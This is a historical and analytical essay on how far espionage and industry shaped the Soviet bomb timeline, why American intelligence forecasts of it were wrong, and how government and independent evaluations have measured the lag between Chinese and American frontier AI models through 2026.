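Many of the stolen papers dealt with plutonium and reactors rather than bomb design, so they could also have shortened the work that determined the test date. The Soviets originally planned a reactor that needed enriched uranium, which the separation plant did not deliver until November 1949. If the production reactor had started only then, and the remaining work had still taken the 14 months it actually took, the test would have come in January 1951, about 17 months later than it did.

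This is the best case for a large saving from espionage, but it leaves out the Smyth Report, the official American account published eight days before Stalin signed the decree for the crash programme. Anyone who read it could learn that the Americans had made plutonium in graphite reactors fuelled with natural uranium. Without spies, Kurchatov would surely have changed his plans then, if not before. The spies told him two years earlier, when he had far too little uranium to build such a reactor. He could use those two years for design and calculation, and the drawings that the GRU obtained went well beyond the published report. The early start and the drawings probably saved him months, but hardly the full 17.

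For espionage as a whole, Burr's estimate of one or two years therefore looks more likely than Khariton's estimate of three. None of these estimates includes what the Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima. Rudolf Peierls, who had been Fuchs's superior in the British project, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Soviet scientists benefited from knowing that the bomb would work. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time this knowledge saved, but it may have saved more than any of the stolen papers, because the crash programme began only after Hiroshima.

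### Comparing the stages

Dividing the American and Soviet programmes into stages shows where the Soviet Union lost the half-year by which it was slower.

| Stage | United States, months | Soviet Union, months |
|---|---|---|
| Start of full effort to first chain reaction | 10 | 16 |
| First chain reaction to first production reactor | 22 | 18 |
| First production reactor to first test | 10 | 14 |
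| Total | 42 | 48 |

The American start date, January 1942, is inferred from Gordin's total of three and a half years for the whole job, so the first American figure is only approximate. The Soviet count starts with the decree of 20 August 1945. On these dates, the Soviet project took half a year longer than the American one, and nearly all of that difference arose before its first chain reaction, while it was collecting uranium and learning to purify it. Kurchatov had a head start in reactor design, but he still had to wait for the uranium metal.

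From the first chain reaction to the first test, the United States took about 31 and a half months and the Soviet Union about 32. (The American stages in the table add up to 32 because of rounding.) It would be easy to conclude that outside knowledge made no difference after 1946. But the Soviet figure combines time saved through knowledge with time lost through shortages and war damage:

Soviet time = American time − months saved + months lost

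The two periods were about 32 months and 31 and a half months, so the time the Soviet Union saved and the time it lost were almost equal. Each could have been about two months or about 24, and the comparison cannot show which. But if a ruined economy delayed the Soviet programme by two years after 1946, the programme must also have made up nearly two years, through foreign knowledge or by driving its workers harder than the Americans drove theirs.

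Documents alone may not have saved so much time at this stage, because much of the skill needed in a plutonium plant is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and can't fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, a study published by the CIA, argues that acquiring this knowledge takes time, and applies the point to the spread of nuclear weapons. Mackenzie and Spinardi argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could even lose the practical skills needed to build a bomb. On this view, the Soviet chemists and metalworkers in the Urals had to learn most of their trade on the job, whatever Fuchs had sent.

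### Britain, France and China

The next three countries to test a bomb had different mixtures of help and urgency.

| Country | Go-ahead | First test | Time taken | Outside help | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Spies, publications, German uranium | Extreme |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | Its own scientists' work on the Manhattan Project | High, with a limited budget |
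| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months | A few scientists from the wartime project in Canada | Low at first, higher later |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | Soviet training and equipment until 1960 | High |

Britain is the most useful comparison because it had better access to American bomb design than the Soviet Union did, yet took 21 months longer to build a bomb. *Britain Goes Nuclear* recounts that British scientists made major contributions to the Manhattan Project before a 1946 US law cut the two programmes off from each other. They came home with experience as well as notes. One of them was Fuchs, Moscow's best source. He ran the theoretical physics division at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory, until his arrest, so Britain could question him directly.

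The British were slower at the industrial stages as well. *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates the country's first reactor to July 1948, although a smaller one at Harwell had been running since August 1947. Depending on which reactor counts as the first, Britain took 51 or 62 months to go from a chain reaction to a test, compared with 32 for the Soviet Union. This was partly because the Americans had kept British scientists largely out of the wartime plutonium plants, so Britain knew much more about the bomb than about making its plutonium.

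The other part is priority. The UK Defence Journal dates the British decision to 8 January 1947 and puts the programme's cost at roughly 11 per cent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952. That was a serious commitment, but British officials couldn't take over factories and mines as Beria did, or staff them with prisoners. The 21-month difference is about as large as most estimates of the time the spies saved. It is only a rough measure of urgency, since Britain also had a smaller economy and heavy war debts.

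France had nobody at Los Alamos and was in less of a hurry. It started its first reactor in December 1948 and did not test a bomb for another eleven years, mainly because no government gave the go-ahead until late 1954. After that it moved slightly faster than Britain had, but it started from a better position. Its first plutonium-producing reactor was already under construction in late 1954, and far more information was public by the mid-1950s. In August 1955, for example, Soviet and Western scientists presented their reactor research at a large conference in Geneva.

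China shows that help and urgency could do little for a country without an industrial base. Its leaders badly wanted a bomb, and in 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply technology and a sample weapon. It never delivered the sample, and it withdrew its advisers in the summer of 1960, during China's famine. China then finished its uranium separation plant largely by itself and tested a uranium-235 bomb on 16 October 1964. The test came a little over four years after the advisers left. Stalin's whole crash programme had taken about as long, even though China had kept the Soviet equipment already in place.

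## Why American forecasts of the Soviet bomb were wrong

Most American forecasts put the first Soviet test in the early 1950s, and a few put it in the 1960s. The test took place in August 1949, and three weeks later the CIA still gave 1953 as the most probable year. A forecaster who assumed in August 1945 that Stalin would work at the American pace would have predicted early 1949, six months too early, but hardly anyone in Washington assumed this.

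### The record

Some of the earliest estimates were among the best. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American war research, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman only that no other nation could reach the American position for some years.

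Winston Churchill's forecast came closest. On 16 August 1945, three weeks after he lost office, he told Parliament that the United States had "at least three and perhaps four years" before anyone could overtake it. ibiblio's *Where Do We Stand?* (1945) reproduces the speech. The Soviet test came four years and 13 days after he spoke.

In the table, the forecasts by individuals come from Gordin, and most of the official forecasts come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

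| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | About 1955 | 6 years late |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 1950–65 | 1 to 16 years late |
| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard | 1951 | 2 years late |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years late |
| 10 December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | 1947 | 2 years early |
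| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1951 | 2 years late |
| 31 October 1946 | CIA | 1950–53 | 1 to 4 years late |
| 1 June 1947 | CIA | January 1950 at the earliest | At least 4 months late |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | 2 to 4 years late |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer | Not "for a long time to come" | No date to check |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 | 3 to 21 years late |
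| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | 3 years 10 months late, or 10 months |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 1 year 4 months late |
| November 1948 | William Laurence | 1952 | 3 years late |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | As in July 1948 | As in July 1948 |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | As in July 1948 | Issued after the test |

Groves's three answers differed because he attached a different condition to each. In September he allowed three years for the science and five years of "major effort" for the industry, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. The meeting notes do not make clear whether the five years would follow the three or overlap with them. In October he said that the difference between five years and 20 depended entirely on how all-out the effort was and how far the other country neglected security. His November estimate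 of 15 to 20 years assumed complete secrecy. His five-year figure for an all-out effort was only a year too long. He was wrong to think that the Soviet Union would not make such an effort, or could not make it in secret.

The physicists Szilard, Bethe and Seitz made better forecasts. Many Manhattan Project scientists had met the leading Soviet physicists between the wars and thought them as able as their colleagues at Los Alamos. But Compton and Oppenheimer, two of the most senior, disagreed. Compton had run the wartime laboratory in Chicago that built the first reactor, and Oppenheimer had run Los Alamos. When Oppenheimer was confronted with his forecast at a security hearing in 1954, he called it "a bad guess."

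The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) made the official forecasts. Many of its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. In an October 1946 report on Soviet weapons, they devoted one paragraph to the atomic bomb and warned that any such estimate was "at best educated guesswork". Steury observes that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate over the next two years.

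### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had good evidence about the size of the Soviet programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer in Berlin volunteered that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun to make 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day. Trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon in boxes addressed to a town in Ukraine. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes what happened next. Lowenhaupt, who wrote it, belonged to the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, which moved early in 1947 to the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA.

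Lowenhaupt's section saw the significance at once. Auer, the German uranium company, had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal, and intercepted letters showed that Nikolaus Riehl's team from Auer was together in the Soviet Union. The section interviewed other engineers who had left Bitterfeld, and by mid-January 1947 it knew that Moscow wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, twice the rate the first engineer had described, and so pure that the factory would have to distil it.

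The section then looked for a non-atomic use that could explain the calcium. American companies made only three to five tons a year for such uses. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium for manufacturers of radio valves. The British did their own survey, and nobody found an ordinary industry that needed so much calcium of such purity.

It took longer to establish where the calcium was going. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist, had gone to the Soviet Union for a job interview and met Riehl at Elektrostal, where he was already producing uranium on an industrial scale. The Soviet authorities let Krebs go home, and he fled to the West. Riehl's former secretary had also received a letter from him with an Elektrostal postmark. Then an American source with access to the Bitterfeld company's records supplied a shipping document showing that three railway wagons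 of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples and found the calcium pure enough to use in making reactor fuel.

From mid-1947 the British had an agent in the Bitterfeld factory who sent monthly box-by-box lists of its shipments. Lowenhaupt thinks that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the operation as the Russians did. Eric Welsh, the head of British atomic intelligence, planned to have the agent spoil the uranium with a trace of an impurity that stops chain reactions, which the Americans supplied. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year, probably because a Soviet plant had taken over the work, and the agent decided that he would get caught, so the Americans put the impurity back in storage after the Soviet test.

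### Sixty tons a month and 514 tons in hand

Thirty tons of calcium were enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal. On 1 June 1947 the analysts wrote that calcium production on this scale pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but added that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for them. They estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground.

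The 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium, enough for a little over seven months at 60 tons a month. The reserves in the ground would last about another three years. Yet in March 1947 Moscow had ordered designs for calcium plants inside the Soviet Union as well, and the plans for one stage left room to double its capacity. A government that expected to run out of ore by about 1951 was unlikely to invest like this, so either the Soviet planners had badly misjudged how much calcium they needed or the American geologists had misjudged the ore.

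The calcium orders showed how much uranium the Soviet Union was preparing to make, which was more than it was making at the time. In 1947 Wismut and the Central Asian mines together produced only about 211 tons, enough to supply a plant that used 60 tons a month for three and a half months. The orders were also good evidence about the ore supply, because Moscow knew more about its own mines than Washington did.

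American analysts estimated fairly accurately how much uranium the Soviet Union already had. According to Soviet figures, the uranium seized in Germany and the output of the main mines totaled at most about 480 tons by the end of 1947. But the analysts underestimated how much was still in the ground. They thought only 2,200 tons existed, but mines in East Germany and the Soviet Union delivered more than 3,000 tons between 1948 and 1950.

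Even so, ORE kept the geological figure. Steury suggests that its scientists were used to hard data and uncomfortable with the "softer" reports of secret agents. "Softer" is an odd word for shipping documents and laboratory analyses, which were at least as hard as pre-war surveys of a country where few people had looked for uranium. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris". He recalls that nobody considered that the Russians might be planning with full engineering information and that the American ore estimates might be too low. The US government had also spent years buying up the world's good ore through the Combined Development Trust, and its officials presumably found it easy to believe this had worked.

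In 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* told Truman that earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves were too low. It raised the number of bombs expected by 1955, to a maximum of 20 or 50 depending on the date of the first, but did not change the forecast for that date. A year later, the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have obtained about 2,500 tons of uranium metal in total by 1957, and that the deposits in Saxony would run out in about a year. Wismut alone delivered nearly 2,500 tons by the end of 1950.

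A shortage of ore would have limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could make, but it could not have justified forecasting a late date for the first one. In 1949 the analysts estimated that two large reactors of the American type would need about 200 tons of uranium to start. In June 1947 they had put the Soviet supply at more than twice that amount. The low estimate of reserves still affected their forecasts, because it gave them a reason to disbelieve the evidence that the programme was large and well advanced.

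### The June 1947 estimate reworked

The CIA made its best forecast in the same June 1947 report. It believed that the Soviets had produced only enough metal for a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in Chicago in December 1942. It then assumed "in the worst case" that the Soviet Union would go on from there at the American pace, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a single bomb.

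The American interval from first chain reaction to first test was 31 months and two weeks, so the rule was:

Earliest Soviet test = first Soviet chain reaction + 31½ months

| Start of the first Soviet reactor | Earliest test under the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 June 1947, as the report assumed | Mid-January 1950 |
| 1 December 1947, near the end of the range that analysts later assumed | Mid-July 1950 |
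| 25 December 1946, the true date | 8 August 1949 |

With the true starting date, the rule gives a date only three weeks off the actual test. The F-1 reactor had been running in Moscow for more than five months when the analysts wrote their report. They later estimated that it had started in the middle or second half of 1947, and so put the earliest date for a bomb at mid-1950.

The reworked forecast is accurate partly by luck, because the time the Soviet programme saved after 1946 happened to equal the time it lost. Still, the analysts had a sound method and were wrong about one fact.

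They also had a clue to that fact. In November 1946 Moscow sent Bitterfeld impurity limits derived from theory, and in February 1947 it sent much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt's section noticed the change but attributed it to a smaller experiment that stopped short of a chain reaction. He later understood that F-1 had started up between those dates and given the Soviet physicists real measurements.

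### The other three years

The most probable date, mid-1953, was 46 months too late. The earliest date was itself ten months too late, almost entirely because of the wrong starting date for F-1. The other 36 months were the gap between the two dates. Lowenhaupt says the engineers in his section would first work out the minimum time a job could take and then judge how far it was likely to slip. For the Soviet bomb, the analysts evidently allowed three years for delays.

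The forecasts were wrong partly because of a report that the Soviet programme was in trouble. In the 1948 memorandum, the CIA told Truman that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This was quite likely true, because Moscow was about to miss its own target of testing a bomb that year. But the CIA admitted in the memorandum that it could not determine what date the Soviets had set. The programme ran two years behind an impossible schedule but was still far ahead of the American forecast.

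The analysts also believed that export controls were slowing the Soviet programme. From April 1946 the United States restricted sales of equipment such as vacuum pumps, and in a March 1948 report the CIA assumed that equipment shortages were holding the Soviet plants back. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the forecast date moved towards 1953. He attributes the controls to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments later coordinated their export bans, but Lowenhaupt, who took part, describes an American measure that stopped an order from the Soviet trading office in New York. Lowenhaupt was unsure whether the controls slowed the Soviet programme at all, though they forced Soviet-bloc factories to make more of their own equipment.

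Two months before the Soviet test, American analysts were leaning towards the view that the Soviets were using heavy-water reactors, when they were in fact using graphite. In a covering note to the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1 July 1949), Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that reliable intelligence supported, for the first time, what had been educated guesses. The intelligence proved that the Soviets had a large programme to make heavy water. If they relied on heavy-water reactors alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson would not rule out a graphite reactor, but said there were not even "low grade rumors" of Soviet graphite pure enough for one.

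The proof of Soviet heavy-water work was genuine but misleading, because that work was a sideline. Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite for speed, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Bitterfeld files also pointed to graphite, because a graphite reactor needs purer uranium than a heavy-water one and the Soviet specifications for calcium were strict enough for graphite. Looking back, Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody had concluded the Soviets were using graphite.

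Arneson also reported evidence that the Soviets had finished what looked like a plant for extracting plutonium. They had finished one, and it had been running for six months. He cautioned that his colleagues might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to process in it, as the Americans had done during the war.

### How Washington found out

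The United States discovered the Soviet test because some officials had prepared to detect one, though they did not expect it soon. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor". In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, assigned the air forces to detect foreign atomic tests. Burr writes that a provisional network was running routinely by the spring of 1949.

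On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flew from Misawa in Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust. When it landed, technicians found traces of it on the filters. This was the detection network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all the others. More flights followed. The Americans warned the British, whose next routine flight was not due until 14 September, and the British sent up aircraft north of Scotland to sample the same air mass. The US Navy found debris in rainwater it had collected in Alaska and Washington.

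On 9 September the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report on abnormal radioactivity in the northern Pacific. His first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Scientists at Los Alamos and at a private company, Tracerlab, analysed samples separately and agreed that the material came from a recent nuclear explosion. By 19 September the Air Force's experts had concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. Outside experts, including Bush and Oppenheimer, supported this conclusion.

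Hillenkoetter's analysts apparently heard nothing of this. ORE repeated its forecast of mid-1953 on 20 September 1949, three days before Truman announced the Soviet explosion, although Steury writes that the forecast last appeared on 24 August, five days before the test. In the September memorandum, which the CIA (1994) later published, ORE thought that the Soviet production reactors were probably still being designed or built, but one had been running for fifteen months.

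The announcement surprised Moscow too, because the Soviet leaders did not know that the United States could detect a test. They later learned how it was done from spies at the British embassy in Washington.

On 17 October Hillenkoetter defended his agency before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He said he did not think "we were taken by surprise", since the error was only a few months. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date from the CIA's estimates. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield was more sympathetic and said that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries.

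Hillenkoetter's defence was poor. He measured the error from mid-1950, but he had told Truman that this was the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible", so he could not fairly claim credit for it. The test also came ten months before that date, which put it outside the CIA's range.

### Weighing the explanations

Secrecy is the first explanation people give for the wrong forecasts. American agencies hid information from one another, and the Soviet Union hid its programme from all of them.

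Gordin stresses the divisions in Washington, where mutual mistrust and classification rules kept agencies from pooling what they knew. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured forecasts of an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured later dates. In early 1949 a committee investigating the CIA also criticised ORE for coordinating scientific intelligence poorly. But by then several agencies had already agreed on the wrong forecast. The Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force all approved the 1948 memorandum. They also sat, with the Navy and the CIA, on the committee that wrote the July 1949 estimate.

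Burr says that ORE failed to consider the information from Bitterfeld. This may be true of the staff who wrote the September 1949 memorandum, but the June 1947 report shows that the nuclear analysts considered the calcium evidence carefully and discounted it. Sharing the evidence more widely would not have helped much if other readers had given it the same weight as these analysts did.

Soviet secrecy was a bigger handicap. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game* describes how Moscow hid its nuclear facilities in ten closed cities. Secrecy explains why the analysts were so uncertain, but not why nearly all of them erred in the same direction, since people who lack information should be about as likely to guess too early as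 too late.

A low opinion of Soviet industry better explains why the forecasts were too long. Groves justified his by citing the backward Soviet economy and his poor view of Soviet engineers and scientists. The CIA's analysts were less openly dismissive, but they treated the American pace as the fastest the Soviets could manage, and the actual Soviet pace was close to it. The shortages Groves expected were real, but he did not account for Stalin. Gordin concludes that the physicists' forecasts were closer partly because they thought mostly about physics, the one part of the work that state terror could not speed up.

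The analysts also left out the help the Soviet Union had received from spying. Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project, yet he seems not to have allowed for it. As late as July 1950, after a British court had convicted Fuchs, the CIA held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Accounting for the spying would have corrected only part of the error. If it saved the Soviets one or two years, subtracting that from the analysts' forecast of mid-1953 would have given a date between mid-1951 and mid-1952.

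Steury thinks the analysts should also have given more weight to the German specialists, because Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. The source he cites does not support this. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt says only that the Germans were just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans had needed more than two and a half years to get from a chain reaction to a bomb test. The analysts were right not to expect a bomb from captured Germans. But they judged that the lack of good ore cancelled out whatever the Germans could contribute, and so underrated what Riehl's team was doing with poor ore at Elektrostal.

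Vague definitions did the most harm to the public debate. Senator Vandenberg, who had guessed two years in December 1945, wrote four months later that the American "secret" would probably not last more than five years. He did not say whether he meant the knowledge or the weapon. The CIA's first forecast was also ambiguous. It put a Soviet bomb at "the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, which was about right if it meant making bombs in series. But by September 1948 the agency was explicitly forecasting the first test explosion, and it was still wrong.

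Gordin's other complaint, that "five years" never got any shorter, fits the CIA's estimates at first. The midpoint of the agency's first range was the beginning of 1952, a little over five years away. Twenty-one months later, in July 1948, its most probable date was mid-1953, still five years away. The agency then kept to mid-1953, so the interval began to shrink.

Steury also suspects that ORE was not paying enough attention. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the Italian election of 1948 seemed more urgent. Inattention helps explain why ORE repeated the same sentence about mid-1953 in report after report, even after the Soviet test. It explains the original mistake less well, because Lowenhaupt's colleagues spent years on the calcium alone.

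Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also based its forecast mainly on the shortage of uranium, had much the same evidence from Bitterfeld, and knew no more about Fuchs than the CIA did. Yet its date for the Soviet bomb was January 1951, two and a half years earlier than the CIA's most probable one. The uranium shortage and the undetected spies therefore cannot alone explain why the CIA chose 1953. Its largest error was probably the time it added for delays, because it believed the Soviet Union could not come close to the American pace.

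### Gordin's lessons for forecasting

Gordin thinks the forecasters of the 1940s had an easy task by modern standards. They were watching one rival develop one technology, which the Americans already understood in every detail. Even so, they had only two earlier programmes to reason from, the American success and the German failure. People forecasting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) have no completed programme to reason from and do not agree on what would count as success.

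He warns against taking comfort from agreement among forecasters. Many informed people said five years, which reassured their listeners, but their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted one another. Agreement is weak evidence unless the forecasters mean the same event and have reached their dates independently. In the CIA's estimates, for example, several agencies endorsed mid-1953 on the basis of a single calculation.

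Gordin also finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect the Soviet bomb later, and that later forecasts were less accurate. Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer fit this pattern, but Bush, Conant and Churchill also knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project and expected a rival bomb within about four years. Inside knowledge probably misled people when it concerned their own side's difficulties. Groves had spent three years overcoming obstacles, and he may have found it hard to imagine a poorer country doing the same.

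Gordin writes that AI forecasters face similar barriers, except that companies now keep most of the secrets. He does not think such forecasts are hopeless. In 1964 the American government correctly announced a few weeks in advance that China was about to test a bomb.

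## How long leads in frontier AI have lasted

The length of a lead in AI depends on which models, tasks and dates a tester compares, because no single event ends it the way a successful Soviet bomb test ended the US atomic monopoly. In most measurements since 2023, the best Chinese models have been four to nine months behind the best American ones. The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and may have widened again by the end of the year.

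Compute means the chips and electricity needed to train and run AI models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The leading American models are closed, which means customers send questions to the developer's computers and receive answers but not the weights. A rival can still use a large number of those answers to train its own model, which is called distillation.

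### Ways to measure a lead

The simplest way to measure a lead is to find an older American model that scores about as well as a new Chinese one and count the months between their releases. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the data for this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. V3.2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index. OpenAI's o3, released seven and a half months earlier on 16 April, scored 146.8.

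A gap in points can also be converted into time. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0, which was 9.4 points more than DeepSeek-V3.2:

9.4 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.67 years, or 8 months

The two methods nearly agree here, but neither is very precise. Epoch's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 141.0 to 147.2, which could shift the result by two or three months in either direction.

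Governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows its method from exam scoring, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, using the formula

probability that the model solves the task = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then reports ability on a scale where each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

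CAISI (2026) used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's model scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months.

The choice of tests explains much of this difference. On one public mathematics test, the two models scored 97 and 100 per cent. But on a programming test that CAISI built and never published, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers choose which results to report, and they can train a model on material that resembles the public tests, deliberately or by accident. Unpublished tests largely avoid this problem. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it chose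 its tests before seeing any scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

Percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 per cent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record, so it must have used a different measure. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 6 per cent below Gemini 3 Pro, but American developers had needed about eight months to improve by that much.

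Experts can consider things that tests miss, such as a model's reliability in daily work, but they rely heavily on the same public scores and often have a commercial stake. All these methods also measure leads from models' release dates. A laboratory may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, so if American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, their true lead is longer than measured.

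### The gaps up to the middle of 2026

By Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Four other measurements, all from December 2025 or later, compare more recent models. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to compare open-weight and closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) made the same comparison with Epoch's index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covered only cyber tasks, meaning finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks.

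| Measured by | Published | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Covers 2023 onwards | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| AISI | December 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average since January |
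| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

The best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models should be close to the gap between China and the United States. Yet within the same month, Epoch published a figure of four months and CAISI published one of eight. CAISI used unpublished tests, which probably explains part of the difference.

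Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at four months and at 8 index points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures probably don't match because the frontier moves in jumps. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens the same day, but the lag in months doesn't change, because it depends on when closed models first reached the open model's score.

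AISI found that the cyber gap, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks. On long simulated attacks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps in sequence, it matched only a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps that open-weight developers might not repeat on the same schedule.

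### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), the company called it the world's largest open-weight model and said its performance approached that of Fable, Anthropic's best public model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

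On the tests Moonshot chose, K3 was about level with OpenAI's best public model and behind Anthropic's. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went further, reporting that K3 had beaten both companies in front-end coding tests (building what users see on a website) run by the evaluation platform Arena. 观察者网 (Guancha), in *"中国AI只差两三个月"，硅谷坐不住了* ("'Chinese AI is only two or three months behind', and Silicon Valley is restless"; 2026), quoted Arena's co-founder Ion Stoica, who thought the lag of open-weight models had shrunk to two or three months, from six to nine. In the same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive claimed a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese rivals.

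A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 well behind the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated attacks completed, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
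| Software weaknesses exploited to the most serious level, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

These results help correct the launch-week claims, but they cover only cyber tasks. The testers called them preliminary and based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain K3's weakness in cyber tasks. That would make sense if American companies stop their public models from helping attackers, because rivals would then have fewer good answers to copy. In that case, K3's cyber results would understate its general ability.

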